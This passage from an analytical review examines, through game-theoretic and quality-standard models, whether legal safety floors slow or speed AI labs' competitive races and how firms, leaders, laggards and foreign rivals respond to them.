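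The offset might have been larger if the labs had had more computing power to shift into capability research. With 25 percent in safety research and 75 percent in capability research, they have nothing left for customers, so they cannot speed up any further. Gan's other experiment leaves them more room because it keeps safety research at 5 percent and makes it more productive. If it becomes 1.5 times as productive, the labs raise capability research to 78 percent, and the risk falls to 59 percent instead of 51. Across productivity increases of 25 to 100 percent, the labs' response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Gan uses both experiments to argue that the White House accord, which does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

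But a floor can also slow a race. Four labs in Gan's model already put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. A 25 percent safety floor would force them to cut capability research to 75 percent or less, because they have no computing power serving customers that they could shift to safety. The same tradeoff arises in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms spend only on speed and safety. Whether labs respond to a floor by speeding up depends partly on whether they have computing power to spare.

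The timing of safety work also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) analyses a single regulated lab that keeps capability research at 50 percent of its compute. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent reduces the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. If the share instead starts above a third and falls as capability rises, customers lose the same amount overall, but the risk drops to 51 percent because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. This suggests that a floor should be high at the start, although the result has not been extended to racing labs.

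### Which results depend on the assumptions?

Racing labs lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers in Gan's model, because their payoff leaves out customer revenue. A real company would lose sales, which works like the cost c in the two-firm example and should make the offset smaller.

Losing customer revenue may not do much to limit how far a lab speeds up under a safety floor. In the paper on a single lab, Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, where the company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and says demand for computing power has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that Anthropic values extra research more than the revenue it could earn by selling the same computing power. But a lab that uses little of its computing power for customers has less to move into research. According to the same statement, paying customers accounted for at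 most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. If capability research already took 70 percent, a safety floor of 25 percent would leave room for it to grow by only five percentage points.

Gan also fixes the safety share instead of letting the labs choose it. If they could choose, they would move computing power from customers to safety even without a law, because their payoff doesn't depend on serving customers. The model can therefore show what happens after someone imposes a floor, but not whether the floor would bind.

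The assumed starting share of 5 percent is at least plausible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) covers how the company allocates its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used an estimated 6 percent of the company's AI research compute during one week in July. Safety's share of all of Anthropic's computing power, including what customers use, would be lower.

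The exact speeds are sensitive to the assumptions. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, three labs put only 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 49 percent. If it makes up three quarters, they put in the maximum of 95 percent. Halving or doubling k has almost the same effects. With k unchanged, labs choose the maximum if the takeoff period would last 9 or 12 months at the baseline research share, but 33 percent if it would last 36 months. Where labs choose the maximum, a higher safety floor would reduce capability research, as it would with four labs.

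The finding that racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow is more robust. It holds in all the cases Gan reports, although the gap shrinks when AI is less dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline.

Gan's claim that the contest for the prize is the main cause of this gap is less well supported. In the baseline, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it after the labs count all of their own hazard closes only 39 percent. In the 25 percent case, the two figures are 69 and 20 percent. The experiments with higher safety shares and more productive safety research use the 75 percent baseline, so the size of the offset at lower levels of danger is an open question.

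All of these results also assume that safety research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) finds that if it achieves nothing, a safety floor that takes computing power only from customers leaves the risk unchanged. Rules that also cut capability research to 7.7 percent raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they lengthen the exposure to risk.

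### Could safer development make firms slow down?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a partly different answer, because its two firms can react to each other. Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep it, so none can reward a rival for holding back.

A simplified case shows what changes. Suppose the firms are level with each other and with current safety knowledge, and that their profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced. If safety knowledge advances at half of their top speed, they could instead keep pace with it, run no risk, and have profits grow by 5 percent a year. Let m be the growth in profits from racing and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. With a constant yearly hazard, racing is worse for both firms when

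hazard > (1 − g)m,

which here means a hazard above 5 percent a year.

If the hazard from racing is 6 percent a year, the firms do better by keeping pace with safety. But if a floor requires precautions, such as better containment, that reduce this hazard to 4 percent, racing becomes more profitable. The firms may then start to race, in which case the floor has raised the annual risk from zero to 4 percent.

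A floor on safety research could have the opposite effect. If it raised the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.7, racing would be worse than restraint for both firms at any hazard above 3 percent, and they could still agree on restraint at 4 percent. The paper also finds more generally that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, while a lower hazard makes it harder. Both racing and restraint are possible at intermediate hazard levels, but only restraint is possible at high ones.

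A real safety floor would probably have two effects. Requirements to test and contain each model mainly make it less dangerous to be ahead of safety knowledge, which favours racing. Requirements to fund safety research help that knowledge catch up, but this second effect depends on firms being able to see and respond to what the others do.

### Limiting speed along with the floor

The AI Futures Project proposes that labs use at least 25 percent of their computing power for safety research, as in Gan's experiment, and at least 70 percent to serve outside customers. The second minimum is meant to stop labs from taking the computing power for safety out of their service to customers. At most 5 percent would be left for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting capability research to 5 percent at all three labs would reduce the risk to 40 percent even if the safety share stayed the same.

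Labs could still try to pass off capability research as safety work. The proposal would therefore make them publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, so that competitors would share any capability gains. This might discourage labs from using their most advanced methods in that work, which could make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of around 5 percent and raise it if the work produced more safety than capability.

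Minimum shares also don't limit a lab's total computing power. Gan points out in the paper on risk ceilings that a lab with a limited research share could buy more chips to regain its speed. A lab that had to cut capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its computing power would need ten times as much computing power to keep its old pace. At the growth rate in Gan's model, that tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

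## How does the effect of a floor depend on the leader's lead?

The three labs in Gan's racing model start at the same level, but in a real race one developer is usually ahead, and its lead gives it some room to be careful. The effect of a safety floor depends on the size of that lead and, even more, on which firms the floor covers.

### A floor that the leader already meets

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer with the highest score, capability minus care, wins the race. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, the follower could draw level by taking 0.2 less care than the leader, which would make its chance of causing a disaster 20 percentage points higher than the leader's. Without a floor, a leader with lead D can raise its level of care to D/e, where e is the enmity between the firms. Above that level, the follower would rather overtake than lose.

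Armstrong and colleagues did not study legal minimums, so what follows is an extension of their model and not one of their results. Let the law forbid both developers to take less care than f. To win, the follower must take more than D less care than the leader, but it can't go below f. A leader that chooses D + f is therefore out of reach, however badly the follower wants to win. A leader that chooses D/e is also safe, because the follower doesn't want to overtake. The leader prefers more care to less as long as it still wins, so it picks the higher of the two, up to full care:

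s = min(1, max(D/e, D + f))

A floor below D(1 − e)/e has no effect. Above that point, the leader's care rises one for one with the floor until the leader takes full care at f = 1 − D.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's care is 0.25 without a floor. A floor of 0.2 raises it to 0.40, even though the leader already exceeded that floor, and lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 60 percent. The leader had kept its care down to 0.25 because a follower willing to take almost no care could otherwise have passed it. Once the follower's care must be at least 0.2, that threat is weaker and the leader can take more care. Only a floor of 0.05 or less would have no effect. So a proposed minimum may reduce risk even if leading firms already exceed it.

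This floor raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.40. It also raises the follower's, from 0.05 to 0.08, because the leader becomes more likely to succeed without a disaster.

The table shows the effect of the same floor for other leads, again with an enmity of 0.8.

| Lead | Care without a floor | Care with a floor of 0.2 | Gain | Floor needed for full care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
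| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

A floor increases the leader's care most when the race is close, but the leader is still more careful when its lead is large. If each developer's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in one of Armstrong and colleagues' scenarios, a floor of 0.2 lowers the average chance of disaster from 59 to 47 percent.

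The effect of a floor also depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead already chooses a care level of 0.4, so a floor of 0.2 adds nothing. At an enmity of 1, the same leader chooses only 0.2, and the floor raises this to 0.4. A floor therefore raises care most when firms are close together and losing is very bad for them.

(If the two firms choose at the same moment, the leader's care without a floor can be anywhere from D to D/e. A floor raises the bottom of this range to D + f, so even a floor too low to raise the best outcome rules out some of the worse ones.)

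### Which firm does the floor have to bind?

The leader's extra care in this model comes entirely from the limit on the follower. If the law bound only the follower, the leader would still choose D + f, as under a common floor.

A floor that binds only the leader can raise the chance of disaster. If enmity stays at 0.8 and the lead at 0.2, a leader with no floor takes care of 0.25, the follower lets it win, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the law requires care of 0.3 from the leader alone, the follower can win by taking care of just under 0.10. Winning this way is worth about 0.10 to the follower, compared with 0.06 if it lets the leader win. The follower therefore overtakes, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90 percent.

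| Floor | Winner's care if the floor binds both firms | Winner's care if it binds only the leader | Winner if it binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Leader |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Follower |
| 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.25 | Follower |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | Follower |

In general, a leader-only floor has no effect up to D/e, lowers care between D/e and D/e + D, and raises it above that. A very strict rule on the leader does some good here because the follower can win without skipping many precautions. But this only holds if there is a single exempt firm, because two equally capable exempt firms would undercut each other.

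(The calculation also assumes that the leader stays at the legal minimum. A leader that knew it was going to lose could commit to full care, and the follower would then win with care of nearly 0.8. But unless the commitment was binding, the leader could cut its care slightly and retake first place.)

Coverage thresholds exempt developers below a certain size, which does no harm if those developers are far behind the leader but leaves out the firms that matter most here if they are close behind. For example, suppose a leader is 0.2 ahead of a second firm, both face a floor of 0.2, and a third firm is exempt. The leader's care stays at 0.40 if the exempt firm is at least 0.32 behind the leader. If the exempt firm is only 0.25 behind, the leader has to reduce its care to 0.31 to avoid being overtaken by it. A leader can obey a floor without losing to an exempt rival only if its lead over that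 rival is at least e × f, the enmity times the floor. With an enmity of 0.8 and a floor of 0.3, the required lead is 0.24.

One-sided rules work better in Gan's racing model than in the Armstrong model, though Gan's rule limits speed and does not set a floor on care. If one of three labs limits capability research to 10 percent of its computing power, the other two reduce their share slightly, from 50 to 46 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 68 percent. That is 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit on all three would achieve. Every lab's research adds to the danger in Gan's model, so restraining one lab removes some of its contribution. In the Armstrong model only the winner can cause a disaster, and a rule that changes the winner can replace a careful firm with a careless one. But in Gan's model with three labs, slight restraint by one makes the others speed up if the prize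 is worth less than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins.

### Foreign rivals

A national law cannot bind a competitor abroad, so when a country's firms are ahead, any floor it sets is to some extent a leader-only floor. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow AI development.

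How much room a country has to require precautions depends on how fast the follower could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. At the start, 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, those ideas run out as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

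A testing requirement that delays the leader by a few weeks would use up only a small part of a 12-month lead. But the lead shrinks as computing power grows. In Gan's scenario, a follower that kept the same distance from a paused leader for two years could then close the gap in 5.7 months. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate China's actual position.

Some domestic rules also lower the danger at home but raise it for the world. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk and a required lag in the models that labs use for research both do this when the foreign follower keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. Gan also assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge only half as fast. Floors on the use of computing power spread the delay more evenly over the period.

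This gives a government two ways to make a domestic floor safer. It can bring the rival under a similar rule, which requires a way to check compliance. *Who Can Say No?* gives a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors. The government can also slow the follower by restricting its research or the flow of ideas to it. In Gan's model, this lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up.

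### What if the laggard gives up?

Competing is free in the Armstrong model, so a follower never has a reason to drop out. Real firms have to pay for compliance, and a high floor could make a weak competitor quit. To see the effect, suppose the follower must pay a cost k to compete, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. It will then overtake only if

s − D − k > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > (D + k)/e.

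The cost of complying with a floor works like an addition to the leader's lead. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 and a compliance cost of 0.2, the leader can choose a care level of 0.50 without being at risk. If a floor of 0.2 creates that cost, the leader's care rises from 0.25 to 0.50. It would rise only to 0.40 if compliance were free.

This result holds when the follower can return at any time, so the leader still has to worry about it. If the follower leaves for good, the leader in the model has no rival and chooses full care. A real company would take too little care even without rivals, because it bears only part of the harm from an accident. The floor would still be needed, but to correct for the harm that falls on others rather than for the pressure of the race.

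The effect of a floor also depends on which firm quits. If two firms are tied for the lead and a distant third drops out, the leaders' level of care does not change, because each is worried about the other. If a costly floor drives out the second-placed firm but a capable foreign rival stays in the race, the leader's room for caution may hardly change.

### Desperate laggards

In the Armstrong model, capability and care fully determine the result, so the follower never wins unless a rule holds back the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds luck to a model of two states competing to deploy a new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait or deploy a version of the technology at once. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge gives it the best chance of winning in that period but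 also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. Only a state at the top level can deploy without risk.

A laggard that has little chance of winning with its current technology waits, since a gamble would probably fail. A laggard that has a reasonable chance and hates losing will gamble, and the leader may then deploy early too, before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's technology will end the race in a given period. If this product is very low, both states wait until deployment is safe. At intermediate values, a tied race is more dangerous than one with a leader. At high values the opposite is true, and the risk falls if the laggard catches up. These comparisons use the safest equilibrium in each case, so actual behaviour could be more dangerous.

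Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The calculations behind this fear turned out to be flawed, but some concern remained until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb.

This qualifies the finding that floors add most in close races. A floor may be most valuable when one side is behind, desperate and still capable, if a laggard can win by gambling. Stafford and colleagues do not include a floor, but their set-up suggests how one would work. A rule against deploying at the limit of one's knowledge would stop a state at the lowest level of knowledge from deploying anything until it had learned more. The leader could still deploy a less powerful version that it understood better. It would also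 have less reason to hurry, because it would no longer need to act before the laggard.

### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence on laggards, but less than its title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the experiment in 2024 and 2025. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every round. The winner's prize was 100 units, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 units for a single round.

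Both preregistered hypotheses failed, and neither was about falling behind. When both players had just chosen safe, each step that a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. A one-step lead would therefore reduce a 60 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 53 percent.

The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis controls for what the participant did in the first round. Without that control, the estimated effect is 21 percent and not significant (p = 0.11). The effect also reverses in some situations. When participants had just chosen unsafe and their rival had chosen safe, each step ahead raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice by about 19 percent.

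A player's position in this game is hard to interpret because it reflects past behaviour. A player who chooses unsafe gains half a step on a rival who chooses safe, so a player who is a full step ahead has made two more unsafe choices than the other. Winners chose unsafe more often than losers. A real AI company can lead because it has more talent or computing power, which had no equivalent in the experiment. The data would therefore not justify a rule aimed only at firms that are behind.

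### When does a leader wait for its follower?

So far the leader has used its lead to take more care while staying in front. It could also use the lead to slow down and let the follower catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when a leader would do this.

A leader can benefit from giving up its lead. A firm races while it is behind, but once the two firms are level, both can keep pace with safety knowledge and run no risk. If the leader races on instead, it keeps its advantage but exposes both firms to disaster for as long as it is ahead of safety knowledge.

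A numerical example shows how the leader's choice between waiting and racing depends on its lead. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety knowledge advances at half of the firms' top speed, and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. The leader starts level with safety knowledge. If it waits, it advances only as fast as safety knowledge does. Its own progress then adds 10 percent a year to its profits, but the racing follower takes away 10 percent, so its profits stay flat until the follower catches up. After that, both firms' profits grow by 5 percent a year without risk. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster occurs.

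A larger lead means more years of standing still before safe growth begins. The table applies the paper's equations to these invented numbers. It gives leads in years of full-speed progress and assumes a constant yearly chance of disaster from racing. The last column covers two firms that are level and can hide their progress.

| Yearly chance of disaster from racing | Largest lead at which the leader waits | Longest hidden period that restraint survives |
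|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Never waits | None |
| 5.5% | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 3.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any lead | Any period |

A floor can lead a firm that is ahead to race or to wait, just as it can with level firms. If containment requirements reduced the yearly danger from 8 to 6 percent, a leader two years ahead would switch from waiting to racing. If research requirements raised the pace of safety knowledge from 0.5 to 0.7 of the firms' top speed, a leader would wait at any yearly danger of 6 percent or more, no matter how far ahead it was.

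Whether the leader waits also depends on what it expects the follower to do. Between 5 and 10 percent in this example, there is a second equilibrium in which both firms race. A leader that slows down for a rival that will never stop gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, such a leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The follower can't solve the problem by slowing down early, because the leader would then have to wait longer for it to catch up.

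### Why hidden capability weakens restraint

Rivals may not know how capable an AI company's unreleased models are. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals see the capability only once it is deployed. Suppose two level firms have been keeping pace with safety knowledge, and one secretly starts to race. If safety knowledge advances at half of top speed and the delay is one year, that firm builds a half-year lead before its rival can respond. The lead remains after the rival starts racing too.

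A firm gains more by cheating when the delay is longer. In the example, firms still hold back with a delay of up to about a year if the yearly danger is 5.5 percent, and up to just over two years if it is 6 percent. When racing is dangerous enough, secrecy makes no difference, because even a firm that could hide its progress would not want to race.

This creates a problem for floors that apply only before release. Say that firms normally deploy a model ten months after developing it, and a new law adds three months of testing. The hidden period grows to 13 months, which is slightly too long for restraint to survive at a danger of 5.5 percent. The law could avoid this by making firms reveal what their internal models can do before release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff from METR, a research group that tests AI models.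 (The model counts danger only from deployed systems. If models are also dangerous while a company uses them internally, there is a further reason to look inside.)

But faster information does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop but can't restart. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep going forever, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection removes that outcome, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When firms only partly trust each other to behave rationally, better monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible to sustain. An early stop becomes sustainable again once detection is fast enough that a firm that stops first can rely on its rival to follow.

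## How do firms respond when safety also sells the product?

Customers pay for some kinds of safety, but the race models assume that taking care slows a firm down and wins it no customers. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, may pay more for a model that rarely gives bad legal advice. When safety attracts customers, a mandated minimum changes how each product compares with its rivals, and firms may raise or lower their own safety in response.

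Economists study this effect in work on minimum quality standards, which are legal floors on the quality of a product.

### A good product and a cheap one

In the usual model, two sellers each choose a quality, pay a one-off cost to develop it, and then set prices. All customers prefer better quality, but some will pay more for it than others. If both sellers chose the same quality, they would undercut each other's prices until neither could recover its development cost. So one chooses high quality and the other chooses low.

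Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a mild standard raises the quality of both products. The standard forces the lower-quality seller to improve, which makes its product a closer substitute for the higher-quality seller's and intensifies price competition. The higher-quality seller then improves its own product to restore some of the difference, even though it already met the standard.

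In an invented example, there are a million possible customers. A product's quality, s, is the most any customer would pay for it in dollars, and customers' valuations are spread evenly from zero to s. Developing the product costs (s²/2,000) million dollars, and extra copies cost nothing. The table shows what the sellers do under different standards, with all money in millions of dollars.

| Standard | High seller's quality | Low seller's quality | High seller's profit | Low seller's profit | Customers' gain | Total welfare |
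|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 253 | 48 | 24.4 | 1.5 | 43.2 | 69.2 |
| 60 | 255 | 60 | 22.5 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 70.6 |
| 80 | 260 | 80 | 19.0 | 0.9 | 52.8 | 72.6 |
| 100 | 250 | Leaves | 31.3 | 0 | 31.3 | 62.5 |

With a standard of 80, the high seller raises its quality from 253 to 260 but has to cut its price from $108 to $97. The low seller raises its price from $10 to $15, but its product is much better. Customers gain more than the sellers lose, so total welfare rises.

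The high seller adds only 7 points of quality when the law makes its rival add 32, so the gap between them still shrinks. In Ronnen's model, the low seller can also profit from a very mild standard, because the high seller moves further upmarket. In this example, that gain is negligible and becomes a loss before the standard reaches 60.

Under a floor, the leader in this model takes more care because it wants to stay different from a rival that has improved. The leader also took more care in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but there it did so because the floor stopped the follower from winning by cutting corners.

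Total welfare in the table covers only the sellers and their customers. Ronnen points out that the case for a standard is stronger for safety products, since they also benefit people who did not buy them.

### When the standard is too high

A standard of 100 reverses the result. The low seller would have to spend $5 million on development and could not earn it back, so it leaves the market. With no rival to stay ahead of, the remaining seller offers slightly lower quality than it did without a standard. It charges $125, and half the customers buy nothing. Welfare drops to $62.5 million, below the unregulated level.

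In this example the low seller leaves once the standard passes about 96, which creates a monopoly. The best standard is therefore just below that point, and a regulator that slightly overestimates what the weaker firm can afford does more harm than one that sets no standard. Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, notes that Ronnen's welfare gain also depends on the standard not being too high.

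### When sellers compete on quantity

In some industries, firms commit to how much they will produce, and the price adjusts until it all sells. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard always lowers total welfare in such a market.

Sellers have less to fear from being alike when they compete on quantity rather than price. Under price competition, the low seller keeps its quality down partly to avoid a price war. If the sellers in the example compete on quantity, the low seller chooses a quality of 90 without any law, compared with 48 under price competition, and the high seller chooses 252. A standard therefore has less to correct. Raising the minimum to 120 gives customers another $3.1 million but costs the sellers $4.4 million, mostly because the high seller loses business to a rival whose quality has improved. Total welfare falls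 from $62.4 million to $61.1 million.

The standard still raises quality, from 90 to 120 for the low-quality seller and by about one point for the high-quality seller. It would be worth having if the safer products also prevented more than $1.3 million of harm to outsiders.

AI companies may be closer to this case than to Ronnen's when computing power is scarce. They must arrange for chips and data centres well in advance, and a company already using all its capacity gains little by cutting prices.

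### When there is a third seller

Scarpa (1998) added a third firm to the model with price competition and found that when a standard forces the lowest-quality seller to improve, the middle seller improves too. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, explains that improving moves the middle seller away from the rival now close below it, but also moves it closer to the top seller and raises its development costs.

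This also leaves the top seller with a closer rival. Tougher price competition has reduced what a firm can earn from the highest quality, so the top seller lowers its quality rather than spending more to pull ahead again. Average quality falls, and so do all three firms' profits. Customers gain overall, but by less than the firms lose.

In Pezzino's model, three sellers compete on quantity. When the minimum standard rises slightly, the highest-quality seller raises its quality a little, the middle one lowers its quality a little, and average quality rises. But the firms together lose about $1.57 for every dollar that customers gain. Pezzino finds that welfare would be highest under a standard so strict that only one firm survives, because otherwise three firms each pay to develop much the same product. This conclusion ignores harm to third parties and treats all the firms as domestic. If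 some are foreign, a standard may produce a net gain for a government that ignores their profits.

More than two serious competitors are at the frontier of AI, so the two-seller result is weak evidence that leading companies will raise their safety when a law makes the others raise theirs.

### When customers have favourite brands

When there are only two firms, a minimum standard can also lead the top seller to lower its quality. In Garella's model, customers care about brand as well as quality, everyone buys from one of the two firms, and one firm can improve its product more cheaply than the other. A firm earns money from an improvement in proportion to its number of customers. When a standard forces the weaker firm to improve its product, some customers switch to it, so the top seller has less reason to pay for quality.

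Let t measure how strongly customers prefer their own brand. If the weaker firm's quality is q, the stronger firm chooses

(3t − q)/(9t − 1)

When t is 1 and quality costs the weaker firm twice as much, the stronger firm chooses a quality of 0.356 and the weaker firm 0.156 without a standard. A standard of 0.3 nearly doubles the weaker firm's quality but lowers the stronger firm's to 0.338. Average quality rises in this case, though Garella shows that it can also fall. The stronger firm's customers are worse off, and customers as a whole may be too.

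Garella also considers customers who cannot see quality clearly, which probably describes most people buying AI. In that case, even a standard that both firms already exceed can affect quality. If customers are unsure how good a new company's product is, a legal minimum rules out the worst possibilities, so they expect more from it. This encourages the newcomer to improve but leads the established firm to cut its quality. If customers are equally unsure about two similar firms, such a standard can raise the quality of both.

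### More customers can mean more harm

A standard that makes products safer and cheaper can also increase how much people use them. In the example with price competition, the share of customers who buy rises from 79 to 81 percent under a standard of 80. Garella describes a model of pollution standards by Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero (2002) in which total pollution may rise even though each product pollutes less, because tougher price competition leads people to buy more. Shavell identified this gap in rules that regulate how carefully firms do something but not how much of it they do.

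*Regulating quality by regulating quantity*, a paper on firms entering a market, proposes limiting the leading firm's output instead of setting a minimum standard, and finds that such a cap can do more for the industry's welfare. The cap protects the low-quality entrant from price competition, so the entrant can afford to invest in a better product.

### Moving before the regulator

So far the firms have taken the standard as given. In *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) consider a leading firm that can commit to its quality before a welfare-maximising regulator sets the standard. They find that the firm's commitment causes the regulator to set a weaker standard, and that welfare falls.

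In the example of two sellers that compete on price, the high seller can bring about a lower standard by committing to its quality before the regulator acts. If the regulator moves first, it sets the highest standard that keeps the low seller in business, about 96. The high seller responds with a quality of 264, and welfare is $74.1 million. If the high seller instead commits first to a quality of only 244, the products are closer in quality and price competition is tougher. The low seller can then reach only 94 and stay in business, so a regulator that wants to keep it in the market can set the standard no higher than that.

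This raises the high seller's profit only slightly, from $15.9 million to $16.1 million. But welfare falls to $71.5 million, almost entirely because the high seller's own product is worse.

Lutz and colleagues take their result as a reason to doubt the benefits of self-regulation and to avoid long delays between a law and the detailed rules under it. This could apply to AI, since developers have published safety frameworks ahead of binding standards. A regulator that bases its standard on what companies promise in those frameworks may be copying a level of precaution they chose with the standard in mind. However, the argument requires a real commitment, such as an investment that would be expensive to undo, and a framework that a company can rewrite next year is not such a commitment.

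### When one company builds on another's model

Many companies that sell AI products take a general-purpose model from a developer and adapt it for a particular use, such as medical screening, rather than training a large model themselves. Lawmakers then have to decide which of the two companies must take the minimum precautions.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this situation as a game in which a general developer moves first and a specialist then adds to its work. Both want the finished product to be safe because safety brings in revenue they share.

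Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 1, and that a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds g and the specialist adds d, their profits are

developer: (g + d) − g²

specialist: (g + d) − d²

Each company adds safety until a further increase would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company's profit is 0.75.

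Now suppose a law requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds that level, but the law lowers its final safety from 1.0 to 0.9. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 even if the developer adds nothing. By adding nothing, the developer earns 0.9 at no cost, which is better than 0.75. The specialist then has to do all the safety work, and it complies because its profit is still slightly positive.

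| Floor on the specialist only | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |

Only floors between 0.75 and 1.0 backfire in this example. Below that range, the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall to the legal minimum. Above 1.0, the floor requires more than the companies would have supplied without it, so safety rises. The developer then adds just enough to stop the specialist from giving up.

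The law can solve this problem by also requiring the developer to add at least 0.5. The specialist then adds another 0.5, and final safety returns to 1.0.

Higher floors on both companies can even raise both companies' profits. Without a rule, each company underinvests because half of the revenue from its work goes to the other. Together they would do best if each added 1, for a final safety of 2 and a profit of 1 each. A promise to do so would not be enough, because once the developer has added 1, the specialist would rather add only 0.5. That would leave the developer with a profit of 0.5, less than it earns without a rule. Floors that require the developer to add 1 and the finished product to reach 2 ensure that both companies add 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

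These results do not depend on an equal split. Laufer and colleagues prove that, whenever both companies receive a fixed share of the revenue and have costs of this form, some floor on the specialist alone will backfire. The larger the developer's share, the wider the range of harmful floors. They also prove that some pair of slightly higher floors, one for each company, will always benefit both.

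A mandated minimum can make matters worse only if the developer is doing some safety work that it can stop doing. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would add any without a law, so neither would have any to cut.

Laufer and colleagues also simulate companies that can invest in performance as well as safety. In one set of simulations, when the law binds only the specialist, the developer puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the specialist. This model has no race, but the developer's response resembles the offset in the race models, where firms meet a floor and then put more into capability.

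### What happens when the companies renegotiate?

The worked case fixes the revenue split at one half. In Laufer and colleagues' full game, the companies negotiate the split after learning what the law requires but before the developer starts work.

The paper's main example has half as much revenue, so each company adds 0.25 without a rule and final safety is 0.5. The law sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. If the companies still split revenue equally, the developer would again add nothing. But they choose the split that maximizes their combined profit, which raises the developer's share from 50 to about 88 percent. The specialist now earns so little that it would drop out unless the developer did half of the safety work. The developer therefore adds 0.245, nearly as much as before.

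Final safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. Profits change more, with the developer's nearly doubling from 0.19 to 0.37 and the specialist's falling to zero. It is hard to see why a specialist with any bargaining power would accept this, since the rule for choosing the split depends only on total profit. Laufer and colleagues report that the backfire also appears in simulations with three other standard bargaining rules.

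### Why Tsoy finds no backfire

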